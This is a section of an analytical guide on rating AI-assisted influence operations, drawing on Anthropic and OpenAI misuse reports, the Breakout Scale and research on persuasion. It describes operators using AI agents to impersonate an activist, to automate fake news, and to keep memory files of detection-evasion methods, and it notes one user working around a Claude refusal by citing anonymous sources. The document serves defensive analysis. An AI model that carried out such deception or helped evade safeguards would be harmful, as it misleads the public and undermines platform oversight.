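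Knowledge of a place is the most disputed of these signals. Forbidden Stories' *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* describes a Russian intelligence network that recruits journalists, infiltrates activist groups and mobilises public figures. That requires people who know whom to approach. But Yayboke, in *Channeling Augustus*, argues that AI agents can map who posts in a country, on which platforms, about what and with how much influence, and can keep the map up to date. Yayboke, who is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, accepts that general-purpose models won't do this reliably on their own. If he is right, a rater should give less credit for local knowledge that is available online. Knowledge that people share only in conversation, such as which newspaper editor owes the mayor a favour, would still count.

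Operators can also use another person's relationships. In the MEK-aligned operation, an AI agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that AI was involved. Their trust came from years of knowing the activist. A rater would overrate the operators by taking these conversations as proof that they had built a network of friends inside Iran.

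### Does sophistication still show who is behind an operation?

In the hacking section of its September report, Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to identify who is running it. Its evidence is that an activist with stolen access keys, several financially motivated criminals and a Russian espionage operator all attacked many victims at once, on a scale that would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also presented the conclusion as a finding about hackers.

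Sophistication was always a weaker sign of government backing in influence work than in hacking, so AI had less of a distinction to remove. Government hackers used to have tools that amateurs couldn't build, but amateurs could always write a convincing lie. Spamouflage, which has links to the Chinese state, posted videos where hardly anyone would see them, while private companies have sold influence operations to anyone who could pay.

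The influence cases in the same report still allow a partial test of the claim. If it holds for influence operations, Claude's work should look much the same whether the operator was a lone individual or part of a state. The table compares seven cases.

| Operator | What Claude produced | What the operator had besides AI |
|---|---|---|
| One man in Bangladesh | Headlines, stories and picture prompts | Scripts and rotating accounts |
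| One user in Kenya | Batches of political posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| French advertising agency | News articles | Some 70 new websites and more than 300 new X accounts |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Manuals, plans and target databases | Dozens of activists and paid promotion |
| MEK-aligned network | Personal profiles, posts and conversations | Television, radio and staffed media outlets |
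| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, contracts and staff assessments | A radio station and an arrangement with the national broadcaster |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Established newsrooms and channels |

The middle column does not reliably separate the states from the private operators. The man in Bangladesh and the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova both had Claude write news stories, and good stories would not show which of them had state backing. The last column separates the two groups much better. The influence cases therefore support Anthropic's claim about producing material, but not about access to an audience.

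Anthropic identified the operators without relying on the quality of their writing, which fits this reading. The Iranian users had named their own institutions and left official branding on documents. The French agency had registered its domains from France and run them on shared infrastructure.

This is still limited support, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, all of which involved Claude, and did not compare them with similar operations from before AI. The influence cases can show that different kinds of operators now produce similar work, but not how different their work used to be.

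### One man in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 picture prompts. At 15 headlines a batch, about 100 runs would produce 1,500 headlines. Someone who assumed that a different person ran each of his 29 accounts would have mistaken his work for that of 29 people.

The output is less impressive than it looks, because one determined person without AI could have produced it in 190 working days, well under a year. This assumes that a person can write 100 headlines a day, or three stories, or find and edit 20 pictures. At that rate, the headlines would take 15 days, the stories 100 and the pictures 75. AI mainly made the operator faster, but Anthropic doesn't give the dates needed to measure how much faster.

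His own choices are better evidence of his skill. He aimed at rural Awami League supporters who had difficulty reading, so he used livestreams and video. He wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers. His system turned the text into audio and video, stored the files in fixed cloud folders and queued uploads through a service that programmers normally use to test software. This took some technical understanding, but Anthropic does not say who wrote the scripts, and a model may have helped him write them.

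He rates as intermediate on the translated skill scale with his AI tools. Without them, he would probably fall between minimal and intermediate, because he would still know his audience but would have to make everything by hand. He has an individual's resources in both cases.

### A French agency's 8,913 articles

A rater who relied on volume would have misjudged the French agency, LKM Company, much more badly. Its 8,913 articles, in about 20 languages, carried the bylines of journalists who did not exist. If a writer can rewrite four articles a day, that many articles would take about 2,230 days of work, or nine people working full time for a year of 250 days. Anthropic doesn't say how long the publishing lasted, and no good source gives a standard rate for such work. The table shows how much the estimated number of staff depends on both assumptions.

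| Articles per writer per day | Writer-days | Writers needed over 250 working days | Writers needed over 125 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,457 | 18 | 36 |
| 4 | 2,228 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 | 891 | 4 | 7 |

The rater might then assume at least one fluent writer for each language, which raises the minimum to 20, and add editors and web developers. The Internet Research Agency's publishing rate would give an even larger number. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people there published almost 1,000 pieces a week at their height in 2016. At that rate, 8,913 pieces would occupy about 69 people for a year.

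Anthropic traced the sites to one operator account. Each prompt asked for the same machine-readable structure, a set length and three or four links to other articles on the site, so that software could publish the result directly. The agency had the model rewrite one story from opposite political angles for different audiences, or add a political angle to a story that had none. Someone had to design this process and choose the angles, but the model wrote the articles. The number of people on the project isn't public, but a few could have run it, possibly only one.

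Evidence that AI does not affect would have corrected the estimate. The agency registered the domains within a ten-week period in mid-2025, and most of the commenting accounts on X were created in June and July of that year. Few real readers responded. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, which suggests a script more than a team of 20 translators.

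The number of articles can also exaggerate how much a client bought. Anthropic suspected that a customer with an interest in that conflict was involved, but only 318 of the articles, fewer than 4%, concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo. One writer producing four articles a day could have written those in 80 days. The other articles may have served different clients or made the sites look like real news outlets.

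A rater can't infer the kind of sponsor from the number of sites either. Domino Theory's *France identifies network of fake news sites managed by Chinese state media* reports that China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences ran 13 fake news sites, far fewer than the French agency did. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers attributed at least 200 new sites to the Russian network Storm-1516. Ranking these operators by number of sites would put an advertising firm above the broadcaster of one of the world's richest states.

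Individual sites can be just as misleading. In June 2023 one pro-Russian site in German published 1,687 articles in a single day, and almost nobody read them, according to Le Courrier de France's *Ce réseau russe publie des milliers d'articles que presque personne ne lit* (2026). At four articles per writer, that would have taken more than 420 writers.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

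Investigators can rarely watch the same operator work with and without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found such a case in DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian-linked operation. Until 20 September 2023 its operators copied articles, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From that day they had one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the new wording was original and some articles contained notes left by the model.

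They analysed all 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period without AI. The researchers used that period for comparison because including the slump in output in the two months before the change would have exaggerated the increase.

A rater who inferred staff from output would have concluded that the operators more than doubled their team in September 2023. But a 2.4-fold increase is modest compared with the common fear of unlimited propaganda. The operators could publish in bulk by copying before they used AI, so their output was already large. Comparing them with a team that wrote every article by hand would have given a much higher estimate of uplift.

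Wack and colleagues also measured the range of topics, using a statistical model that divides each article among 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is higher when the article spreads across more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so the typical article mixed more subjects, though the site as a whole did not necessarily cover more. A separate classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

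To test whether quality had suffered, researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine and analysed 880 responses. They drew ten articles at random from before the site began using AI and ten from after. Reading an article from either period increased agreement with its main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the result means that AI rewrites did about as well as the originals. It doesn't show that the model wrote better than the operators could, because there is no sample of the operators' own writing.

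The researchers could not rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time. Its choice of sources certainly changed, and Fox News covers different subjects from The Gateway Pundit. One site is also limited evidence of what AI will do for others.

The leaked notes may be the most useful finding for a rater. Some described an article as taking a cynical tone towards NATO, or as favouring Republicans as instructed. A careful editor would have deleted them, but the operators published the fluent articles AI gave them without reading them properly. Their best-known success came from a different skill. They invented a story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts and spread it through social media and foreign outlets until tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

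### What a post costs

AI also affects estimates of an operator's budget. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled the cost of writing short social media posts. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from press reports on Russian troll farms. He then drew thousands of random values from these ranges and got an average cost of $0.44 per human-written post.

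He assumed that most operators would have people check a model's drafts. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *a* how many times faster that person can check drafts than write posts, *c* the model's cost per draft and *p* the share of drafts good enough to use. The model saves money when

(w/(aL) + c) / p < w/L

The left side is the cost of producing and checking one draft, divided by *p* because some drafts are unusable. The right side is the cost of writing a post by hand. Since *c* is tiny, *p* must exceed roughly 1/*a*. If checking is five times as fast as writing, an operator needs only about one usable draft in five. Musser let *a* range from 2 to 10 and found that AI saved money, on average, once 25% of drafts were usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost by up to 70%.

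These figures are now out of date. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a short piece of text) for GPT-4, and Musser allowed 40 tokens per post. The table applies his method to late 2026 prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*. Like his calculation, it counts only the text the model writes, not the instructions it reads.

| Way of producing posts | Cost per post | Cost of ten million posts |
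|---|---|---|
| People write them | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| People check drafts, with three in four usable (2023) | About $0.14 | About $1.4 million |
| GPT-4, unchecked (2023) | $0.0024 | $24,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, unchecked (2026) | $0.0016 | $16,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unchecked (2026) | $0.0002 | $2,000 |

The price of the top AI model has fallen by only a third, but the top model has become far more capable, so the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year.

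Cheaper tokens hardly change Musser's result for operators who still check every draft, because wages already made up nearly all of their costs. Even a free model would save them only 73% if checking were five times as fast as writing and three drafts in four were usable. Operators save much more when people stop checking. In 2023, Musser thought this was unlikely for most campaigns, but workable for those that only wanted to distract people. The Bangladeshi operator's system now runs with little supervision, and modern models need less correction than GPT-4 did.

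A rater who priced ten million posts at human wages could therefore overestimate the cost of writing them by more than $4 million. Musser's model covers only content, however, and an operator still has to pay for accounts, proxies and distribution. These should now make up most of a budget estimate.

### Agents that coordinate accounts

Coordination used to be evidence of management, because somebody had to tell the accounts what to post and when. AI agents may be able to decide this for themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated an influence operation in which AI agents played both the operators' accounts and ordinary users. The operators' agents coordinated without human intervention. They did so almost as strongly when they had only minimal information about each other as when they discussed strategy.

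A simulated audience is much easier to study than a real one, but may be easier to influence. The experiment shows that agents can act together, but not that real people would follow them or that a platform would fail to detect them.

The MEK-aligned operation is a similar case in actual use, with more human control. Its members shared an AI agent platform where each workspace kept long-term memory files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session, and Anthropic saw no coordination between the users. But people still ran the operation, with a committee approving material and correctors passing their work to managers. A rater who saw only well-coordinated posts could not tell whether such a committee existed, so coordination alone should no longer raise the grade for planning.

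### Two ratings for one operator

The best way to handle uplift is to give two skill ratings, one for the operator with its tools and one for the operator alone. The first describes what defenders face now. The second estimates what the operator would do if it lost its tools or met a problem the tools couldn't solve. One resource level is enough, since it counts the people and money an operator controls. The rater must not infer the number of people or the amount of money from AI-made output.

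A rater can reach the two ratings in four steps:

1. Rate what the operation did, ignoring who or what did it.
2. List the tasks that AI performed, with the evidence for each, such as chat records or notes left in an article.
3. Decide what the operator would most likely have done instead.
4. Rate that version of the operator, as a range if necessary.

Chat records are especially useful for the second step because they show which ideas came from the user. The Kenyan operator chose the political messages before using Claude. In the Central African Republic, reused templates showed that most of the planning had happened elsewhere, so the operators get the credit for it. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources, which also shows some skill of the operator's own.

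The ratings with and without AI will often be close. LKM Company rates as intermediate at most with its tools, because its sites and accounts were easy to link. Without AI it would have had fewer sites in fewer languages but similar strengths and weaknesses, so the correction affects its estimated staff more than its skill rating. The two ratings would be much further apart for the student with the ten-language bulletin.

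There are good arguments against a second rating. Operators may no longer work without AI. Someone who loses one account can open another, and some operators run open-weight models themselves. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* found that a Russian network does this. Rating such operators without AI could be like rating a photographer without a camera. Using AI well is also a skill. The people who wrote the MEK-aligned network's memory files had learned methods that the average user hasn't, and one operator in Anthropic's cases was building a course to teach such methods.

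The second rating is also mostly guesswork. DC Weekly is a rare case where we can see an operation's work from before it adopted AI, and platforms often can't tell whether an operator used AI at all. Two analysts could agree on everything an operation did and still disagree about what its operators would have done without AI. A busy reader may then average the two ratings or quote whichever is more alarming.

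Because of these objections, the rating with tools should be the main one. It rests on observed behaviour, and defenders have to plan for the operator as it is. The rating without AI should be optional, carry lower confidence, and be given only when investigators have direct evidence of what AI did. Skill in directing AI should count towards both ratings if it reflects judgement the operator would have without AI, such as choosing a good target or noticing a bad draft. If a rater knows only that the articles are fluent and numerous, the rating without AI should be "not assessed".

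## Comparing the rating with the audience reached

A skilled or well-funded operator may still fail to find an audience, so investigators rate reach separately. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed before he joined OpenAI. Brookings published it in 2020, and Nimmo gave fuller definitions and examples in an essay for a handbook by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

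### The six categories

| Category | How far the material spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | The Internet Research Agency's 2019 memes, which reached several American communities but only on Instagram |
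| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the mainstream press reported on it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from the Internet Research Agency |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians pass it on | The guitarist Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
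| Six | It causes a direct effect on policy or in the real world, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

A community here means like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities as well as social media.

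An operation moves up when its material reaches a new kind of audience, and it can skip categories. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One as long as nobody shares its posts elsewhere, because its readers already agree with it. If a pop star repeats one of the posts, the operation goes straight to Category Five. A news article can move an operation to Category Four even if it doesn't endorse the operation's claims, because it still exposes new people to them.

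The reach of a long campaign rises and falls, so Nimmo's essay treats the campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category. A useful record gives the campaign's usual category and its highest one, with the date it reached the highest.

The scale rates only how far material spreads, not the operator's skill or resources, or whether anybody changed their mind. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) explains that Nimmo chose evidence investigators can see while an operation is still running, so that they don't have to measure changes in the audience's behaviour. He calls the result "potential impact". People can't be influenced by material they never see, but they can also see it and be unaffected.

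The Breakout Scale doesn't measure audience size either. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), which compares six frameworks, lists neither views nor engagement among the scale's indicators. A story in a newspaper with 900 readers can therefore rank above a video that two million people watched within one online community.

### Skill, resources and reach

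Skill does not determine reach, since Spamouflage got very different results from similar work. In November 2020 its operators posted a video on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter with a headline that ran most of its words together. The only accounts that shared it on Twitter belonged to a cluster with cartoon cats as profile pictures, so Nimmo put it in Category Two. When they posted another video, about the pandemic in the United States, on the same three platforms, Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to his 1.7 million followers, which made it a Category Five moment. Secondary Infektion also stayed in Category Two for years, apart from the trade documents that Jeremy Corbyn presented.

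The table compares resources with reach in twelve recent operations. OpenAI and Anthropic assigned the categories. The resource levels are estimates using the levels in the STIX list, and several are uncertain.

| Operation | Resource level | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | individual | One |
| French agency's news sites | organization | Two |
| Turkish firm's accounts in Malaysia | organization | Two |
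| MEK-aligned network | organization | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news stream | individual | Three |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | government | Three |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | government | Three |
| Rybar | organization | Three |
| Trolling Stone | unknown | Four |
| No Bell | unknown | Four |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | organization, with state direction | Four |
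| Dark Clark | organization | Five |

Resources are a poor guide to reach in this group. One man in Bangladesh ranks above a French advertising agency, a Turkish technology company and an exile movement with its own television channel. The operations with known state direction are all in Category Three or higher, which may mean states can get their material into places that others can't. But twelve cases that two companies chose to publish can't establish a general rule. The companies also affected the results. Anthropic, for example, closed the French agency's account before the agency's sites could build a genuine audience, so nobody knows what category they would have reached.

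Skill does not predict the audience reached any better. The French agency and the Bangladeshi operator both rate as roughly intermediate in their use of AI tools, yet the audiences they reached are one category apart. OpenAI found that typical posts from the elaborate International Burke Institute drew few views. Dark Clark reached the highest category but owed little of its success to AI-written propaganda. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it for campaign content.

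### Seven tweets from one prompt

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a case that comes close to a natural experiment, where some conditions happen to stay constant while others vary. It concerned the Russian media network Rybar ("fisherman"), and OpenAI called the operation Fish Food. The operation's main user asked ChatGPT for seven English tweets in a single prompt, and investigators later found six of them on six different X accounts, none with a declared link to Rybar.

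The most popular tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and drew more than 150,000 views, while the least popular came from an account with 827 followers and drew 57. The same user had the same model write both tweets at the same moment, so the use of AI can't explain why one got about 2,600 times as many views as the other. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers was the more likely cause.

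Six tweets can't show how much of the difference was due to followers. The texts were not identical, and whoever posted them may have saved the best one for the biggest account. The large account got about one view for every four followers and the small one about one for every fourteen, so something besides the number of followers probably mattered too, such as the time of posting, how active the followers were, or how X's software recommended the tweets. The batch included no tweets written by a human, so it can't show whether AI made the tweets more or less popular.

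A rater who looked only at Rybar's writing could misjudge it. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers, and many of the other accounts that posted the user's material had tens of thousands of followers. But OpenAI could not establish how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the X accounts, so a rater shouldn't count all those followers as Rybar's own.

Accounts that share a supplier can also make material seem to spread further than it did. Investigators matched another batch of comments to posts on four Telegram channels. Two of the posts quoted the other two, so the channels would have seemed to be picking up each other's views, but one ChatGPT user had generated all four texts. Someone who counted each channel as a separate community might mistake the quotes for evidence of spread and raise the operation's category.

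Rybar's prices are also a poor guide to its reach. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients, including X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual website of "investigative journalism" about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another proposal described an election interference team that would recruit local agents and organise large events. OpenAI found no trace in Africa of the proposed campaigns, which were priced at up to $600,000 a year. It also saw no mainstream outlet amplify Rybar's content, and rated the operation at the top end of Category Three.

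### Real outlets and a radio station

Two operations in the same report had far fewer followers than Rybar but reached a higher category. One of them, Trolling Stone, promoted the cause of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users worked from several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The users ran Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets and commented on their own articles. They also complained about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of Rudnev under the magazine's posts about music.

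The operation's pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions, shares or comments. But some of its articles appeared on regional news sites in Argentina, so OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Four. OpenAI does not know how the articles got there. Editors may have liked them, or the sites may have published whatever people sent in.

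No Bell, which probably originated in Russia, also reached the low end of Category Four, although one of its Facebook pages had only about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. It placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university library or in Norway's national research database, and a photograph of him matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. Another of the operation's articles proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

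The operators did not need polished writing to get their articles published. One Ghanaian site published an article that was garbled because somebody had removed the dashes to hide that AI wrote it. The placements are evidence that the operators had access to outlets with weak checks, which is less impressive than convincing a careful editor.

The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic is also in Category Four, but it had a much more direct route to listeners. Anthropic based the rating on daily broadcasts through Radio Lengo Songo, amplification on Telegram and coverage by local news outlets. Since the Wagner Group had created the station, the operators did not need to persuade an independent editor to put them on air.

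Owning a broadcaster is not enough for Category Four. The MEK-aligned network had television, satellite radio and shortwave radio, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because it relied on its own media and amplifier accounts. The two ratings are consistent if the decisive difference was that other outlets carried the Central African material.

This follows Nimmo's rule, but it means that a station half a country listens to every morning could stay in a low category if nobody else repeated its stories, while an article on an obscure regional news site could qualify for Category Four. Anthropic gives no listening figures for Radio Lengo Songo, and OpenAI gives no readership for the Argentine and African articles, so these reports don't show which of the three operations reached the most people. A rater should record the audience size beside the category whenever it is known.

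### How consistently raters apply the scale

Under Nimmo's definitions, an operation reaches Category Two if it appears on several platforms. Category Three also requires several communities to share its material. The table compares five of Anthropic's ratings with the evidence it gave for them.

| Operation | Anthropic's rating | Evidence given | Category the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
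| Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, no breakout into genuine communities | Two |
| MEK-aligned network | Two | Several platforms, mostly its own media | Two |
| Bangladesh | Three | Matching videos on several Bangladesh-focused channels, no wider audience found | Two, or Three if the channels had separate audiences |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Three | Several platforms, shared by channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Two, or Three if the channels served separate communities |
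| UAE campaign | Three | Activity on several social media platforms | Two |

The Bangladeshi case is the clearest problem. Anthropic saw videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok that matched the operator's output, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels and profiles that posted them. If the operator ran all of these himself, the operation fits Category Two. Category Three could be right if independent channels had posted his videos for their own followers. Anthropic could not identify all the channels involved, so "Two or Three" would have been a more accurate rating.

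The Malaysian and UAE operations are hard to tell apart from the published evidence. Both ran fake accounts and published on more than one platform, and Anthropic did not confirm a wider public response to either. Investigators may have had unpublished reasons for putting them in different categories, but outsiders can't check those.

Nimmo regards Category Three as a possible tipping point, after which journalists may soon notice the operation. He suggests telling the platforms at that stage but not immediately telling the public, because publicity could push the operation into Category Four. A rater who assigns Category Three too readily may cause unnecessary alarm about an operation that nobody is watching.

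OpenAI's ratings are easier to follow in the cases above, perhaps because the scale's inventor works in the field and had already settled many of these questions. For example, OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One because the activity stayed on one platform with no sign of a breakout. But OpenAI also uses the labels "low end" and "top end", which are not in Nimmo's definitions. These labels are useful descriptions, but two raters could easily disagree about where the low end stops.

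The definition of Category Six has also changed. The 2020 Brookings summary includes any operation that calls for violence, which, read literally, would cover a threat posted to only a few followers. Nimmo's 2022 essay requires a credible risk, meaning that the operator shows both the intent and the apparent ability to cause a specific effect. The later definition is better, and raters should say which one they used.

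Raters could disagree about Dark Clark even under the later version. OpenAI put it in Category Five, but the operators had demanded events about Ukraine in fake emails, and they reported that schools in Lima had held them. If that is true, the emails had a direct effect in the real world, and a strict rater could choose Category Six. If the operators made it up, the events shouldn't count.

### Evidence on changed opinions

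A category for how far an operation spread doesn't show whether it changed opinions. Researchers have studied this in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Experiments show people a piece of propaganda and ask what they think. Field studies look for changes among people who came across real operations in ordinary life.

Experiments, including the DC Weekly survey, have repeatedly found that AI-written material can persuade people. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues published a larger survey in *PNAS Nexus*, with more than 8,000 Americans and articles from Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns. About 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read an original article and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, now a very old model.

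Conversation may persuade people more than articles do. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on almost 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The models changed opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would be unlikely to deter an influence operator.

However, the participants in these experiments had agreed to read or talk, and real operators can't rely on their audiences to do so. If each of Rybar's tweets raised agreement by about 19 percentage points, as Goldstein's GPT-3 articles did, the tweet with 57 views would have won over about 11 people and the one with 150,000 views about 29,000. Both estimates are far too high, because a view may last half a second, one person may account for several views, and many of the viewers were probably followers who already agreed.

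Field evidence is much less dramatic. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*) combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with records of posts that could have appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Internet Research Agency posts, and exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who were already likely to oppose Hillary Clinton. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Christopher Bail and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020. Among about 1,200 Twitter users they surveyed in late 2017, those who interacted with the agency's accounts showed no substantial change on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour.

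These studies are good evidence against large effects from the agency's tweets, but they do not cover its work on Facebook and Instagram or the hacked emails that Russian military intelligence leaked. A sample of 1,500 people can't detect a shift of a few thousand votes in a close state. Both studies concern operations from before generative AI, when the agency could not have argued at length with every reader.

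Little other field evidence is available to fill the gap. The Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* calls the empirical research "limited and scattered". SAUFEX's *Module* (2026), a lesson from a consortium that studies foreign information manipulation, treats how Russian interference affected the 2016 election as an exceptionally difficult question.

The sensible default for a rater is that an operation had no known effect on opinion, whatever its category. The experiments are a reason to watch for operators who gain a willing audience, especially in private conversation, but they are not evidence that any particular campaign succeeded.

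### Harm without a large audience

Some critics think this comparison gives too much weight to audience size. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the Breakout Scale for operations that try to go viral but finds it inadequate for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities. The paper's proposed alternative would also consider people's individual conversations with AI and the information that models contain.

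Harassment is the strongest example. Most posts by the Chinese "cyber special operations" drew almost no engagement on Western platforms, but some of the work was aimed at a single person. According to reports OpenAI saw, operators used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan user on X and sent that person terrorist images in private messages. They also posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law.

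The reports claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not confirm most of this, and three prominent targets were still active on X at the end of November 2025. But one of them, Hui Bo, had a restricted account by then, and people who searched for him found impostors instead. The operators claimed to have caused both. Counting the communities and platforms an operation reached would not measure how much this affected him.

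Other operators want to reach a few useful people. In the MEK-aligned operation, Anthropic found that users had analysed about 52,000 messages and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The UAE campaign's operator wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither should mention the UAE. Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. If it did, reaching a small group of diplomats might have been more useful to the sponsor than getting a million views.

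These cases justify a separate entry for harm to particular people, with its own evidence. Raising the Breakout category instead would make the scale useless for comparing spread. The cases also don't show that every small operation is effective, since most posts that nobody reads have no effect.

Planted material is a less certain problem. An operator can publish articles for search engines and chatbots to find, without needing human readers at first. The French agency's internal links, for example, were meant to improve its sites' search rankings. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from Pravda, a Russian network of websites, about a third of the time. Later that year, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a rate of about 5% and found that chatbots mostly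 cited the network on obscure subjects that reliable sources had not covered.

The two results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions, and both concern models that have since been replaced. A rater can test current chatbots by asking several of them about an operation's claims in words an ordinary user might choose. If they repeat a claim and cite the operation's sites, that is evidence of reach, and the rater should record it with the date and the exact questions.

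General distrust is the hardest effect to assess. People who constantly hear about fake accounts may start to doubt real ones, even if no operation fooled them. EU DisinfoLab found that most of the frameworks it compared recognise risks such as distrust of institutions but offer no clear method for measuring them. The Breakout Scale was not designed to cover the combined effect of many operations on public debate. A rater also couldn't fairly attribute this distrust to one operator, since scandals, honest mistakes and exaggerated warnings about influence operations can all contribute to it.

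## Writing the judgement and checking it for error

Most people who use a rating never see the evidence behind it, so the rater has to tell them in the text what the evidence shows, what is guesswork and what would prove the rating wrong. US intelligence agencies have had rules for this since 2007, after the 9/11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand better analysis. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved them again in June 2023.

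### Observations, assumptions and judgements

ODNI tells analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. For example, an analyst may have information that forty accounts posted the same photograph of a flooded school within four minutes. Concluding that one operator controls all forty accounts is a judgement. It assumes that the photograph didn't circulate in a parents' chat group whose members then posted it themselves. If that assumption is wrong, there is no influence operation.

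Analysts should state an assumption like this whenever the judgement depends on it, and explain what follows if it is false. They should also consider other explanations and name the evidence that would change their minds. In this case, the login records would probably show which explanation is correct.

When the evidence fits more than one level of skill or resources, the rater can give a range and name the most likely level within it. The range should be as narrow as the evidence allows, because a range of "none to strategic" would be correct for every operator and so give the reader no useful information.

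### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI gives analysts two sets of words for probability and strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
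| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A rater could write: "The operator is likely to return within a month. Our confidence is low, because we have seen it return only once before."

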